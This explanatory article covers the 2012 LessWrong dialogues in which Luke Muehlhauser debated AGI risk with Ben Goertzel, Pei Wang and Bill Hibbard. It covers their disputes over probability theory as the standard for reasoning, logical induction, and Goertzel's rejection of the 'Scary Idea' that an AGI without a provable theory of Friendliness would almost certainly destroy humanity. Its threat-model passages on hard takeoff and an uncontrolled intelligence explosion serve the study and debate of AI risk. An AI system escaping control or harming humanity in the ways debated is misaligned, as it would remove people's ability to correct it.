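# The 2012 LessWrong dialogues between Luke Muehlhauser and AGI researchers

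## The participants, the format and what they agreed on

The Muehlhauser dialogues are three written debates about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, held them in 2012 with the researchers Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard, and published them on the website LessWrong. Goertzel and Wang disputed the institute's main claims about why AGI would be dangerous and what people should do about it. Hibbard agreed that AGI would be dangerous, but worried more about who would control it than about AGI that nobody controlled.

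### The institute and the AGI researchers

The Singularity Institute was a small non-profit that studied the risks of AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000. While answering questions on Reddit, Muehlhauser described it as the largest organisation working to make smarter-than-human AI safe and beneficial, and as "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and its reports from 2012 now carry the new name.

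The Singularity Institute was the largest organisation in this field, but still a minor one. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build Skype, discussed it by phone and email with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn knew of only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how one counted, and thought the institute's main contribution was to have pointed out the problem at all. Karnofsky saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect from people with such aims. LessWrong readers raised a similar complaint with Muehlhauser in the comments on *Video QA with Singularity Institute Executive*, where one asked what progress the institute had made on the problems it called the most important in mathematics, computer science and philosophy.

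Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, in 2009. Members write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down. Many members already knew the institute's arguments and vocabulary, so Muehlhauser had a friendly audience.

Most AI research at the time aimed at particular tasks. In a June 2011 interview with Dambrot, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, Goertzel gave the examples of military scheduling, finding documents online and playing chess. Researchers who wanted to build a general intelligence had formed a small, separate field. Goertzel had founded its conference series, Wang was chief executive editor of its *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, and Hibbard had a paper under review at the journal. Because Muehlhauser's three correspondents all came from this field, their opinions are weak evidence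 of what AI researchers in general believed.

Muehlhauser had a practical reason to want to persuade these researchers. He wrote in a letter to Hibbard that a select few people did the most promising work on AGI, and that changing some of their minds might delay key insights by years or decades.

### The four participants

Muehlhauser joined the institute in 2011. According to a short Computer History Museum biography, he wrote dozens of articles, whose subjects included predicting technology, the theory of an intelligence explosion and the science of how people reason. He also hosted a podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*, according to Singularity 1 on 1. He came to the debates as an advocate and writer, while his correspondents had spent far longer on machine intelligence. In the letters he relies heavily on two papers he co-wrote, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*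 with Anna Salamon and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* with Louie Helm. He cites the second under an earlier title, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*.

Goertzel chaired the AI company Novamente and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. OpenCog combines Probabilistic Logic Networks, his system for reasoning with probabilities, with several other AI methods, on the view that each has different strengths and weaknesses. His team was using it to control characters in virtual worlds. He told Dambrot that he had a detailed plan for a human-level thinking machine and that following it for about a decade would produce one, though he added that he could be wrong. The idea of raising an AI, which comes up again in his letters, was current among AGI researchers some years earlier. Reason (2007) described Goertzel's self-improving AI avatars alongside an IBM project whose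 leader wanted to raise a machine like a child.

Goertzel was also closer to the institute than the tone of his letters suggests. In 2011 he was one of its advisers. *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of academic essays, includes a chapter by Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", followed by Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. So Goertzel accepted that machine intelligence could grow very fast, but doubted that the result would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

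Wang taught at Temple University in Philadelphia and had built the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program that draws conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more evidence arrives. He designed it on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or resources for the problems it faces. He based most of what he told Muehlhauser about safety on the same assumption.

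Hibbard was an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and had written the book *Super-Intelligent Machines*. On his project's website, *The SSEC Machine Intelligence Project*, he wrote that he looked for connections between neuroscience and computer science, and that one has to understand how intelligence works to analyse how intelligent machines would affect society. By 2012 he was writing mathematical papers on how to define an AI's goals. He meant the one under review, "Model-based Utility Functions", to help with the technical side of AI safety, although he considered the political side harder.

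### Letters and dates

The dialogues consist of dated letters, written without a moderator. The correspondents often quote each other and answer point by point. Muehlhauser posted the finished text on LessWrong, where readers argued about it in the comments. He split the exchange with Goertzel in two and published the first half before the second half began.

| Dialogue | Letters (2012) | Published (2012) |
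|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, part 1 | 13 January to 11 March | 16 March |
| Wang | 7 to 20 April | between 20 and 24 April |
| Goertzel, part 2 | 11 April to 1 May, then an undated reply from Goertzel | between 1 and 10 May |
| Hibbard | 8 April to 7 July | 9 July |

The exact dates come from GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong. The Wang dialogue was posted between the date of its last letter and 24 April, when a comment linked to it. The second part of the Goertzel dialogue was posted between the date of its last letter and 10 May, when another post linked to it.

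The writing of the four texts overlapped more than their order of publication suggests. In April Muehlhauser was arguing with all three men at once, and each of them sent him a letter on 20 April. He recommended the same paper, Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", to Wang on 8 April and to Goertzel three days later. He was also running MIRI, whose *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) lists the Wang dialogue among that month's output, along with nearly a dozen papers that Muehlhauser was developing and the launch of a separate organisation for teaching rationality.

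The series stopped with Hibbard. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that dialogue as part of a series, but Muehlhauser's *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (2012), which he last edited on 9 July, lists only these three researchers. Public interest had dropped by then. On GreaterWrong, the first Goertzel dialogue has 161 comments and Hibbard's has 16.

### Six statements offered as common ground

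Muehlhauser opened each correspondence with a list of what he took both sides to believe. In the first dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the list amounts to this:

1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it.
2. People can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course, because powerful technologies can destroy it, people are often stupid, and they are unlikely to halt technological progress of their own accord.
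4. AGI is likely this century.
5. AGI will completely transform the world, after a slow or a "hard" (very fast) takeoff. It is a potential existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future, but if people do it wisely it could be the best thing that ever happens to them.
6. It will take careful effort to make sure that AGI turns out well for humanity.

He revised the wording for Wang, and again for Hibbard.

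| Subject | Goertzel, 13 January | Wang, 7 April | Hibbard, 8 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human failings (3) | people "are often stupid" | unchanged | people "often behave not in their own best interests" |
| Scale of change (5) | AGI will "completely transform the world" after a slow or hard takeoff | AGI will "greatly transform the world", with no mention of takeoff | as for Wang |
| Danger (5) | "a potential existential risk" | unchanged | "existential and other serious risks" |
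| Aim of the effort (6) | "good things for humanity" | "good things rather than bad things for humanity" | as for Wang |

Most of these changes are stylistic, but two affect the argument. Without the phrase about takeoff, a person could accept the list and have no opinion on how fast an AGI would improve, although speed was central to the institute's case. The new wording about danger came from Hibbard. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he recalled asking for it because he worried more about AI serving a narrow group of people than about extinction.

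The three men also agreed in different ways. Muehlhauser told Goertzel that they "seem to agree", and Goertzel's reply that day addressed a question about methods of reasoning but did not go through the list. Hibbard accepted all six statements but noted that predictions are uncertain. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) opens with Muehlhauser's report that Wang had privately accepted them "depending on what is meant by 'AGI'". This condition mattered because Wang replied on 8 April that AGI as Muehlhauser and Salamon defined it would never be built, so under the institute's definition he denied that AGI was likely this century. On the same day, Muehlhauser wrote to Hibbard that Goertzel and Wang had agreed with the statements, without mentioning Wang's condition.

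Someone could accept every statement and still concede little. A "potential" risk may be a chance of one in two or one in a thousand, and "careful effort" could mean a mathematical theory worked out in advance, ordinary good engineering, or laws. In his first letters to Wang and Hibbard, Muehlhauser proposed a much stronger conclusion, that anyone who valued humanity and believed AGI was an existential risk due this century should want to speed up research that makes AI safer and slow down research that makes it more capable. Wang called this recommendation wrong. Hibbard wanted more safety research but thought that nobody could slow capability research down. Muehlhauser started on a different subject with Goertzel because he suspected that they disagreed about how to reason about the world in the first place.

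### What other AGI researchers thought

Three correspondents are too few to represent even a small field. The LessWrong Wiki page *Muehlhauser interview series on AGI* lists three other attempts from the same period to collect opinions. One is the *Machine Intelligence Survey*, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2011.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel also published a survey in 2011 of 21 people who had attended the field's 2009 conference. Most of them expected human-level AI within the coming decades. The median respondent gave even odds that by about 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The respondents disagreed strongly about the timing and order of the milestones. These answers fit the statement that AGI is likely this century. But the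 sample was tiny, and people who attend a conference on building AGI are more likely than other computer scientists to believe that it can be done soon.

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who was often critical of the institute, instead emailed AI researchers a standard set of questions and published their replies. He asked by what year they expected human-level machine intelligence and how likely they thought badly designed AI was to cause human extinction. Wang was among those who replied. A fixed questionnaire makes answers easy to compare, but the comparison depends on everyone reading "human-level" the same way. Muehlhauser's letters had the advantage of letting Wang argue about what "AGI" meant.

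### Terms used in the letters

The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm described the plan as programming an AI to want what people want before it improves itself beyond anyone's control. They argued that the first difficulty is specifying what people want.

One proposed answer was to *extrapolate* human values. People often want things because they are misinformed. A patient who doesn't know he is allergic to penicillin might ask for it, but an AI that extrapolated his values would act on what he would want if he knew. Yudkowsky proposed doing this for humanity as a whole and called the result coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Muehlhauser explained to Hibbard that an early "seed" AI would learn people's values and work out what they would value if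 they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. It would then use the answer to write a *utility function* for a more powerful successor. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an AI that follows it always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

The argument for settling an AI's values in advance depends on the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI, that machine can design a better one, which can design a better one still. In a *hard takeoff*, this happens too quickly for people to correct mistakes in the goals of the early versions. If the process takes decades, people can watch what the machines do and repair them.

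A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Someone may want money to pay for her children's education and lose interest in it once the fees are paid, but still care about her children. Muehlhauser held that an advanced AI would change its instrumental goals as it learned but would have reason to protect its final ones. Wang distinguished the goals an AI is given from the goals it derives from them, and expected the two to diverge as the AI gained experience.

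*AIXI* is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. The agent receives observations and numerical rewards and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It starts by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its surroundings work. A program that is *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The agent discards each program that conflicts with its observations. It then uses the remaining weighted programs to predict the reward from each course of action, and takes the first step of the best one. The prediction method alone, without the rewards and actions, is called Solomonoff induction. No real computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and some of them never finish.

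The debaters disagreed sharply about the value of this model. Hibbard credited it with starting the mathematical theory of AGI. Wang denied that AIXI was intelligent at all, because he defined intelligence as a way of coping with limited resources, and AIXI's are unlimited. Muehlhauser treated it as a standard to approach. When asked how he would program an AI to form an accurate picture of reality, he told Goertzel that he would use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and of Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the best expected result given its probabilities.

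## Goertzel on whether probability theory is the standard for reasoning

Muehlhauser opened the first dialogue by saying he suspected that he and Goertzel reasoned by different methods. He wrote that two scientists who share a method can still reach different conclusions from the same data, whereas scientists and theologians disagree about the method. Part of his evidence was a tweet in which Goertzel quoted the novelist William S. Burroughs calling rational thought a failed experiment. Goertzel answered that he had tweeted the line because it was funny, and that he was "a huge fan of logic, reason and science". But he did doubt the particular theory of rationality that Muehlhauser favoured.

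### Technical and semi-formal rationality

Muehlhauser called his theory "technical rationality". Its standard for good reasoning consists of logic, probability theory and decision theory, which cover what follows from what, how strongly to believe an uncertain claim, and which action to choose. The theory also includes the psychology of cognitive bias, which studies how human brains systematically fall short of that standard.

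Goertzel contrasted this with "semi-formal rationality", his name for the broad kind of rational thought that scientists and engineers practise. He wrote that semi-formal rationality had produced science, mathematics and technology, while technical rationality had no such record. He had once consulted on a project about the neurobiological causes of bias in professional data analysts. He expected reducing their bias to improve their work, but he did not know whether it would help more than changing their workplace culture.

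Muehlhauser called the example a straw man, because technical rationality would recommend against teaching the analysts about bias if doing so would make a project worse. That is correct by definition, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a technique's failure cannot count against a theory that always recommends whatever works best. Muehlhauser also claimed that science had succeeded because it approximates ideal probabilistic reasoning better than faith or tradition does. Goertzel found this naive and pointed to his essay *Science, Probability and Human Nature* (2004), which tries to do justice both to the objectivity of science and to its dependence on society. He named his position "sociological/computational probabilism", so he too gave probability a part in explaining science.

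Goertzel then distinguished the belief that rationality is in principle the right way to solve problems from the belief that deliberately using the tools of technical rationality is a good tactic in practice. He thought some LessWrong members held both too strongly. A person can hold either belief without the other. When discussing the track record, the two men often missed each other's point because Muehlhauser was defending the principle while Goertzel's example was about the tactic.

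### The Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem

The case for the principle depends largely on two mathematical arguments, and Goertzel raised both of them himself.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the *Dutch book* argument in the early twentieth century. If a ticket pays 1.00 when a claim is true and nothing when it is false, an agent that believes the claim to degree 0.6 should consider 0.60 a fair price for the ticket. If the agent gives 0.6 to "it will rain tomorrow" and also 0.6 to "it will not rain tomorrow", a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay 1.00, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If it gives 0.4 to each claim, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from it for 0.80 and collect 1.00. The agent avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two numbers add up to 1, and similar bets guarantee a loss for an agent that violates the other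 laws of probability.

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox argued for probability theory without appealing to bets. As Van Horn (2003) summarises, he proposed a few intuitive requirements for any system of reasoning about plausibility and showed that only systems equivalent to probability theory meet them. One requirement, consistency, is that every way of working out a conclusion's plausibility must give the same answer. For example, a doctor should end up equally confident in a diagnosis whether she considers the blood test or the symptoms first.

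Cox's proof has gaps. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern found that the result fails without further assumptions, and he considered the assumptions that make it hold "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". Dupré and Tipler want to justify the Bayesian approach, but in *The Cox Theorem* they accept Halpern's counterexample and look for simpler assumptions. Goertzel's objection is different and would apply even if the proof had no gaps.

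Goertzel had heard both arguments years earlier. In 2005 he posted to a mailing list that his AI system and probability theory gave different answers to a logical puzzle, then found that they agreed. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Re: Hempel's Paradox*, told him that he should have suspected his own mathematics as soon as the answers differed. Yudkowsky called probability theory a "sanity check" because, in his view, an engineer may use any shortcut that saves computing time but needs the exact theory to recognise when the shortcut has produced an absurd result.

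Yudkowsky also showed how one kind of shortcut can miss a guaranteed profit. Some systems represent a belief as a range of probabilities, and buy tickets only below the bottom of the range and sell only above the top. Suppose such a system gives both rain and no rain a range from 0.40 to 0.60. Nobody can force it to lose money, but it will refuse to buy both tickets at 0.45 each, even though doing so would guarantee a profit of 0.10. This applies to Goertzel's design, because OpenCog's Probabilistic Logic Networks system extends a theory that works with ranges of probabilities.

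### Reasoning without enough time

Goertzel objected that the assumptions behind these proofs hold only for minds with unlimited computing power. One example is a person who has a pencil and five minutes to find out whether a hundred-digit number is prime. The rules of arithmetic already settle the answer, and probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable one a probability of 0. The person may therefore answer only 0 or 1, but has no time to find out which is correct. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) explain in *Inductive Coherence* that a reasoner that obeys the theory must likewise be certain of the output of any computation that eventually finishes.

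The person can still make a sensible guess. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime. If the last digit is a 7, neither 2 nor 5 divides the number, and the chance rises to about one in 92. If the digits do not add up to a multiple of 3, it rises again, to about one in 61. All of these estimates break the laws of probability, even though they are reasonable and each improves on the one before by thought alone.

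Neither proof helps here. Cox requires that estimating from the frequency of primes give the same answer as dividing by every possible factor, but the person could ensure this only by finishing the division. A bookmaker who has used a computer to find that the number is not prime could also sell the person a ticket on its being prime for 0.016 and keep the money. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that a bookmaker can exploit a customer by knowing just one logical fact that the customer doesn't. To be safe, a customer must therefore know every logical consequence of what he believes, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*. People do not normally call someone irrational for losing a bet to a better-informed opponent, so the Dutch book argument no longer separates foolish beliefs from ignorant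 ones when it is applied to hard mathematical questions.

A defender might reply that Cox's consistency requirement covers only the connections a reasoner knows about. Someone who has not yet multiplied 17 by 24 could then give "the box holds 17 × 24 beads" and "the box holds 408 beads" different probabilities. This removes the contradiction but does not determine which probabilities to assign before the reasoner proves the connection, as Garrabrant and colleagues note of similar proposals.

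So Goertzel was right about the assumptions. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, had recognised the problem by 1950. MIRI came to agree. *Logical Induction*, a paper by its own researchers, states in its introduction that probability theory "lacks the tools to manage uncertainty about logical facts".

### Whether to approximate the ideal

Muehlhauser granted that nobody has infinite computing power, but called probability theory "an ideal that can be approximated by finite beings". He said the same of Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses, and appealed to its provable optimality for a reasoner with infinite computation. Solomonoff induction predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a limited amount of error. It has also been useful as a model. Statisticians often follow the same basic procedure on a smaller scale, combining many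 predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising the complicated ones. Goertzel himself gave Solomonoff's theory as the motivation for favouring simple programs in the part of OpenCog that learns small programs.

But Goertzel denied that the ideal is a guide for finite minds. He replied that no theorem identifies the best way to reason about uncertain knowledge when computation is extremely restricted. Muehlhauser was assuming that the best way is to apply the rules of probability explicitly, which Goertzel called an act of faith.

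Chess shows why the assumption needs an argument. An ideal player would examine every possible continuation. A player with one minute who tries this will analyse the first legal move or two in great depth and never look at the others. He will usually lose to a player who relies on rules of thumb, though her method looks much less like the ideal.

*The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) makes a similar criticism of Cox's and de Finetti's theorems, arguing that they show that some probabilistic model exists, which may not be useful. Many models usually fit the same situation, and some may be far more irrational, in the everyday sense, than a model that breaks the rules of probability. For example, a man who is certain that his neighbours are spies can still assign probabilities that follow those rules.

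Goertzel had been more specific in the 2005 discussion. A complex AI has to allocate its attention, work out which of its parts deserve credit for a success, form new concepts and steer its own chains of inference. He wrote that it can do all this consistently with probability theory, but that the theory provides no method for doing so. Yudkowsky concedes most of this when he answers that probability theory was never meant as a fast algorithm. His "sanity check" is also easier to defend than Muehlhauser's plan to build an AI from approximations of the ideal. But the check has limits, because the person with the hundred-digit number cannot compute the exact answer to check against.

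Goertzel overstated his case when he called the arguments "irrelevant to reality" except as inspiration. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain can notice its mistake with limited computing power. The laws of probability remain a good test wherever the logical connections are easy to see. The lack of a theorem about limited reasoners does not favour Goertzel's mixture of methods over Muehlhauser's approximations.

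Goertzel kept working on the question after the dialogue. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2013) lists him, Marcus Hutter and Wang among the speakers at a workshop called "Probability Theory or Not?". Goertzel's paper was titled "Probability Theory Ensues from Assumptions of Approximate Consistency", so about eighteen months after the dialogue he was deriving the theory from something weaker than perfect consistency. IEET's *Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), a summary of an interview about the paper, lists probability theory as "a key tool" for building advanced, rational AGI. Such a derivation narrows the gap he had complained about but does not close it, because a reasoner with little time also needs to know how much consistency is worth the time it takes.

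### Logical induction and its successors

The most developed answer to the problem of limited reasoners is *logical induction*, which replaces the all-knowing bookmaker with a market of limited traders. Every mathematical statement has a ticket that pays 1.00 if the statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets a price for each ticket, which represents its belief in that statement, while a slow theorem prover announces new proofs. The traders are programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

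A trader can make money without knowing whether a statement is true, by buying both the statement and its denial when together they cost well under 1.00. The reasoner has to correct its prices or keep losing money, and so it learns the connections between statements.

Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to build such a reasoner. They require traders to change their bets smoothly as prices change, so for any trader there are prices at which it would make no trades. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adds more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the large trader would make no trades. They proved that the resulting beliefs become consistent in the long run and reflect many patterns well before those patterns are proved. For instance, if the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner comes to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim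 that a particular one is a 7.

This supports Muehlhauser's hope that there is a precise standard for reasoners who are not logically omniscient, and the standard is related to the Dutch book argument. It does not answer Goertzel's question about severely restricted resources. The authors call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its running time "abysmal". Its guarantees concern the long run, and nobody can compute how long that will be. The algorithm also cannot decide what to think about, which was one of Goertzel's worries in 2005.

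A related result counts against Muehlhauser's reply more directly. One might want an ideal reasoner to avoid certainty about anything unproved, to grow certain of a general law as it checks every instance, and to respect some basic logical consistency. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can even approximate beliefs with all of these properties. Logical induction lacks the second. The advice to approximate the ideal is therefore incomplete, because some attractive ideals cannot be computably approximated and someone has to decide which property to drop.

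*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) addresses decisions rather than beliefs. Its agent faces a long series of choices, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. It considers hypotheses that predict high rewards, tests infinitely often every one that it can compute efficiently, and follows those whose predictions prove correct. This is closer to Goertzel's concern with what works, but the standard again applies only in the long run because it relies on unlimited testing.

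*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from a habit of mathematicians. When they know nothing about how two quantities are related, they guess that the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and revise the guess if someone finds a connection. The paper lists conditions that a general method for making such guesses should meet and reports that no existing candidate meets them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) deals with statements that no finite check can settle. For example, "Some whole number is at least as large as every other" is true in every finite range but false for the whole numbers overall, so a market cannot settle it by checking longer and longer ranges.

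The question was still open in September 2026, when Levine's *Math for AI safety* described logical induction as "one answer" to it. Some AI designers start from Muehlhauser's assumption. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes an AI that gives some settled questions probabilities other than 0 or 1 only because it lacks the time to compute the answers. The paper treats this difference from the ideal as an error that more computation reduces.

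### Induction, consciousness and psychic phenomena

Goertzel also named limits of rational thought that are unrelated to computing power. One was David Hume's problem of induction: no argument shows that past patterns will continue, so scientists take this on faith. He said the same of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Muehlhauser referred him to Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. Goertzel read it as expressing a faith in endless questioning, which he said he shared. Solomonoff induction still assumes a form of Occam's razor, since it favours shorter programs before any data come in.

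Goertzel argued that scientists decide by social agreement what counts as evidence, and that this may work less well for conscious experience than for the flight of a basketball. Muehlhauser asked whether Bayes' theorem stops being true when applied to consciousness. Goertzel said it is always true in a formal sense, but that nobody can fully formalise the connection between mathematics and experience.

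Goertzel also strongly suspected that precognition, extrasensory perception and remote viewing exist, a view that most scientists reject. He thought parapsychologists had already gathered a significant amount of solid data, but that the effects might depend on their wider context, including the experimenter's state of mind, which would make controlled experiments hard to design. Muehlhauser did not pursue the subject, and Goertzel's objection to the proofs does not depend on it.

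### How much the AI dispute depends on this

The difference had shrunk by the end of the discussion. Muehlhauser wrote that he was unsure how much they disagreed about Solomonoff induction and probability, since both accepted that no machine would use the exact methods. Goertzel saw these as useful tools for building an AGI, while Muehlhauser treated them as its foundation. Both planned to use probability in an AI. Probabilistic Logic Networks includes Bayes' rule, and Goertzel (2020) was still developing probabilistic reasoning for OpenCog, by then together with a logic that tolerates contradictions.

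Most of the argument about danger doesn't depend on whether probability theory is the standard for reasoning. An AI could cause a catastrophe if it was very good at achieving the wrong goals, and a mixture of probability and rules of thumb might make it good enough. A reader could agree with Goertzel about Cox's theorem and still fear OpenCog, or agree with Muehlhauser about probability and expect a well-raised AGI to be harmless.

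The two disputes overlap when someone predicts a real machine's behaviour from the mathematics of an ideal one. In March Goertzel applied his point about limited resources to goals. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, he argued, so a real AGI might act partly on other processes and drift away from a pointless goal. The disputes also overlap in the institute's plan for safety. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that relating practical methods to algorithms that provably behave well would help engineers build reliable AI. That hope is weaker if, as Goertzel suspected, the provable algorithms have little in common with any machine that is practical to run.

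## Goertzel on the missing argument for near-certain catastrophe

Goertzel accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity, but he rejected the claim that it almost certainly would unless its builders first had a rigorous theory of Friendliness. He called this claim the Scary Idea and complained to Muehlhauser in March 2012 that nobody at the institute had ever written down a clear argument for it.

### The 2010 blog post

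Goertzel introduced the name "Scary Idea" in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He had recently described his AI project, OpenCog, on the blog, and commenters influenced by the institute had replied that they hoped it would fail so that it would not kill everybody. One compared going ahead with an AGI of uncertain safety to committing the Holocaust. The quarrel was awkward because the institute had helped pay for OpenCog's launch in 2008. Goertzel had also held the title of director of research at the institute for a time, though he directed only OpenCog there.

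In the post, Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely" to end the human race against its will. In the dialogue, he said "almost certain". The institute's supporters also worded the claim in many ways. The wording affects how strong an argument the claim needs, since an 80% chance might count as highly likely, but few people would call it almost certain.

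Goertzel had never found the argument in one place, so he assembled it from conversations and online writings. It had four premises. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon lose them. A hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it. Finally, a hard takeoff that starts from a design that isn't provably Friendly will probably produce an AGI with no respect for people's right to exist. Goertzel granted that the conclusion made sense given its premises, but he found only the first reasonably plausible and doubted the rest.

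Goertzel planned to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics by experiment. Once scientists had a theory, humanity could decide whether to go further or pause. A believer in the Scary Idea would object that an early system might go through a hard takeoff before anyone finished the study.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Any proof about a physical computer depends on current physics, which scientists may revise, and "safety" is too vague to turn into a mathematical goal. He strongly suspected that a highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable. Unpredictability is a reason for caution, since builders who cannot predict a machine cannot rule out disaster, but it doesn't make disaster nearly certain.

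### A mind picked at random

In his March 2012 letters to Muehlhauser, Goertzel recalled a course on the singularity that he and his father had taught at Rutgers University in 2010. He said that Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser's co-author, told the students in a guest lecture that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its creators worked carefully from an explicit theory of Friendliness.

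Goertzel asked Salamon for an argument. She answered that a mind picked at random from "mind space", the set of all possible minds, has effectively zero chance of being friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like design, and then raise it carefully as a member of society. Salamon then said that he must at least admit a non-zero risk, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel was paraphrasing the exchange from memory, although he mentioned that a recording existed. He said he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky and several others from the institute over the years.

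Goertzel's reply defeats the argument as he reports it. The rarity of friendly minds in mind space is relevant only if builders have little influence over which mind they get. Similarly, almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, but a new novel is unlikely to be, because novelists do not choose letters at random.

Design and upbringing might have little influence on an AGI's goals. If engineers can control an AGI's abilities closely but its goals only loosely, they will get a very capable machine whose goals could lie anywhere in a wide range, most of which may be bad for people. The dispute therefore depends on how much control design and upbringing give over an AI's goals. Salamon left this question out of her argument, and Goertzel assumed in his plan that they would give enough control.

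Her second answer was a different claim, because a non-zero risk could be one in a million. She did not need near-certainty to justify alarm. About seven billion people were alive in 2010, so even a 1% chance of killing everyone meant 70 million expected deaths. That would justify a large research effort, but not telling Goertzel that his success would almost certainly kill everyone, which was what had upset him. He also thought delay would do harm, because an AGI might cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. He joked that anyone who held it up over speculative fears was killing his grandmother.

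### Muehlhauser's concession

Goertzel asked the institute to publicly either repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or say that it was a common intuition among its members but had no rigorous argument behind it yet.

Goertzel did not require the argument to be mathematical. He wanted something like the philosopher David Chalmers's paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which he described as dull in places but precise. Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the institute's staff, had promised him a systematic argument after the 2010 post but had not delivered it. Others told him that he would find the arguments implicit in Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts if he studied them long enough. Goertzel suspected that anyone who tried to write a rigorous version would discover huge holes in it.

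Muehlhauser replied the same day that he was frustrated too, and wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier. He stated publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least not to his satisfaction. He also promised to write up the arguments for whatever he ended up believing once he had formalised them, which could be weaker than the Scary Idea.

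Goertzel thanked Muehlhauser for a "genuinely rational response". Muehlhauser had conceded less than Goertzel asked for, since he called the idea a view rather than an intuition. A person can have good reasons that he has never set out in order. But outsiders cannot check such reasons, and people were citing them against Goertzel's work as though the institute had proved its case.

### A paper he agreed with

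Muehlhauser had proposed that he and Goertzel discuss "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which he wrote with Salamon. The paper makes three main claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. The second is that if it arrives, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will produce vastly superhuman AI. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, whereas a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

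Goertzel agreed with nearly all of this, so he thought it beside the point. He called it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism", a view he already shared with Ray Kurzweil and most other believers in a coming singularity. He found the claim about destruction almost obvious because of the word "could". Like the "potential" risk in Muehlhauser's opening list, it implied no particular probability, so Goertzel could endorse the paper and keep building OpenCog.

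Muehlhauser answered that he had written the opening chapter of a book about the intelligence explosion, not about the institute's ideas. He wanted to make the basics clear first, including that the institute did not rely on Kurzweil's detailed curves of accelerating progress. This order was sensible, but it left the Scary Idea undefended.

### The AI Nanny and GOLEM

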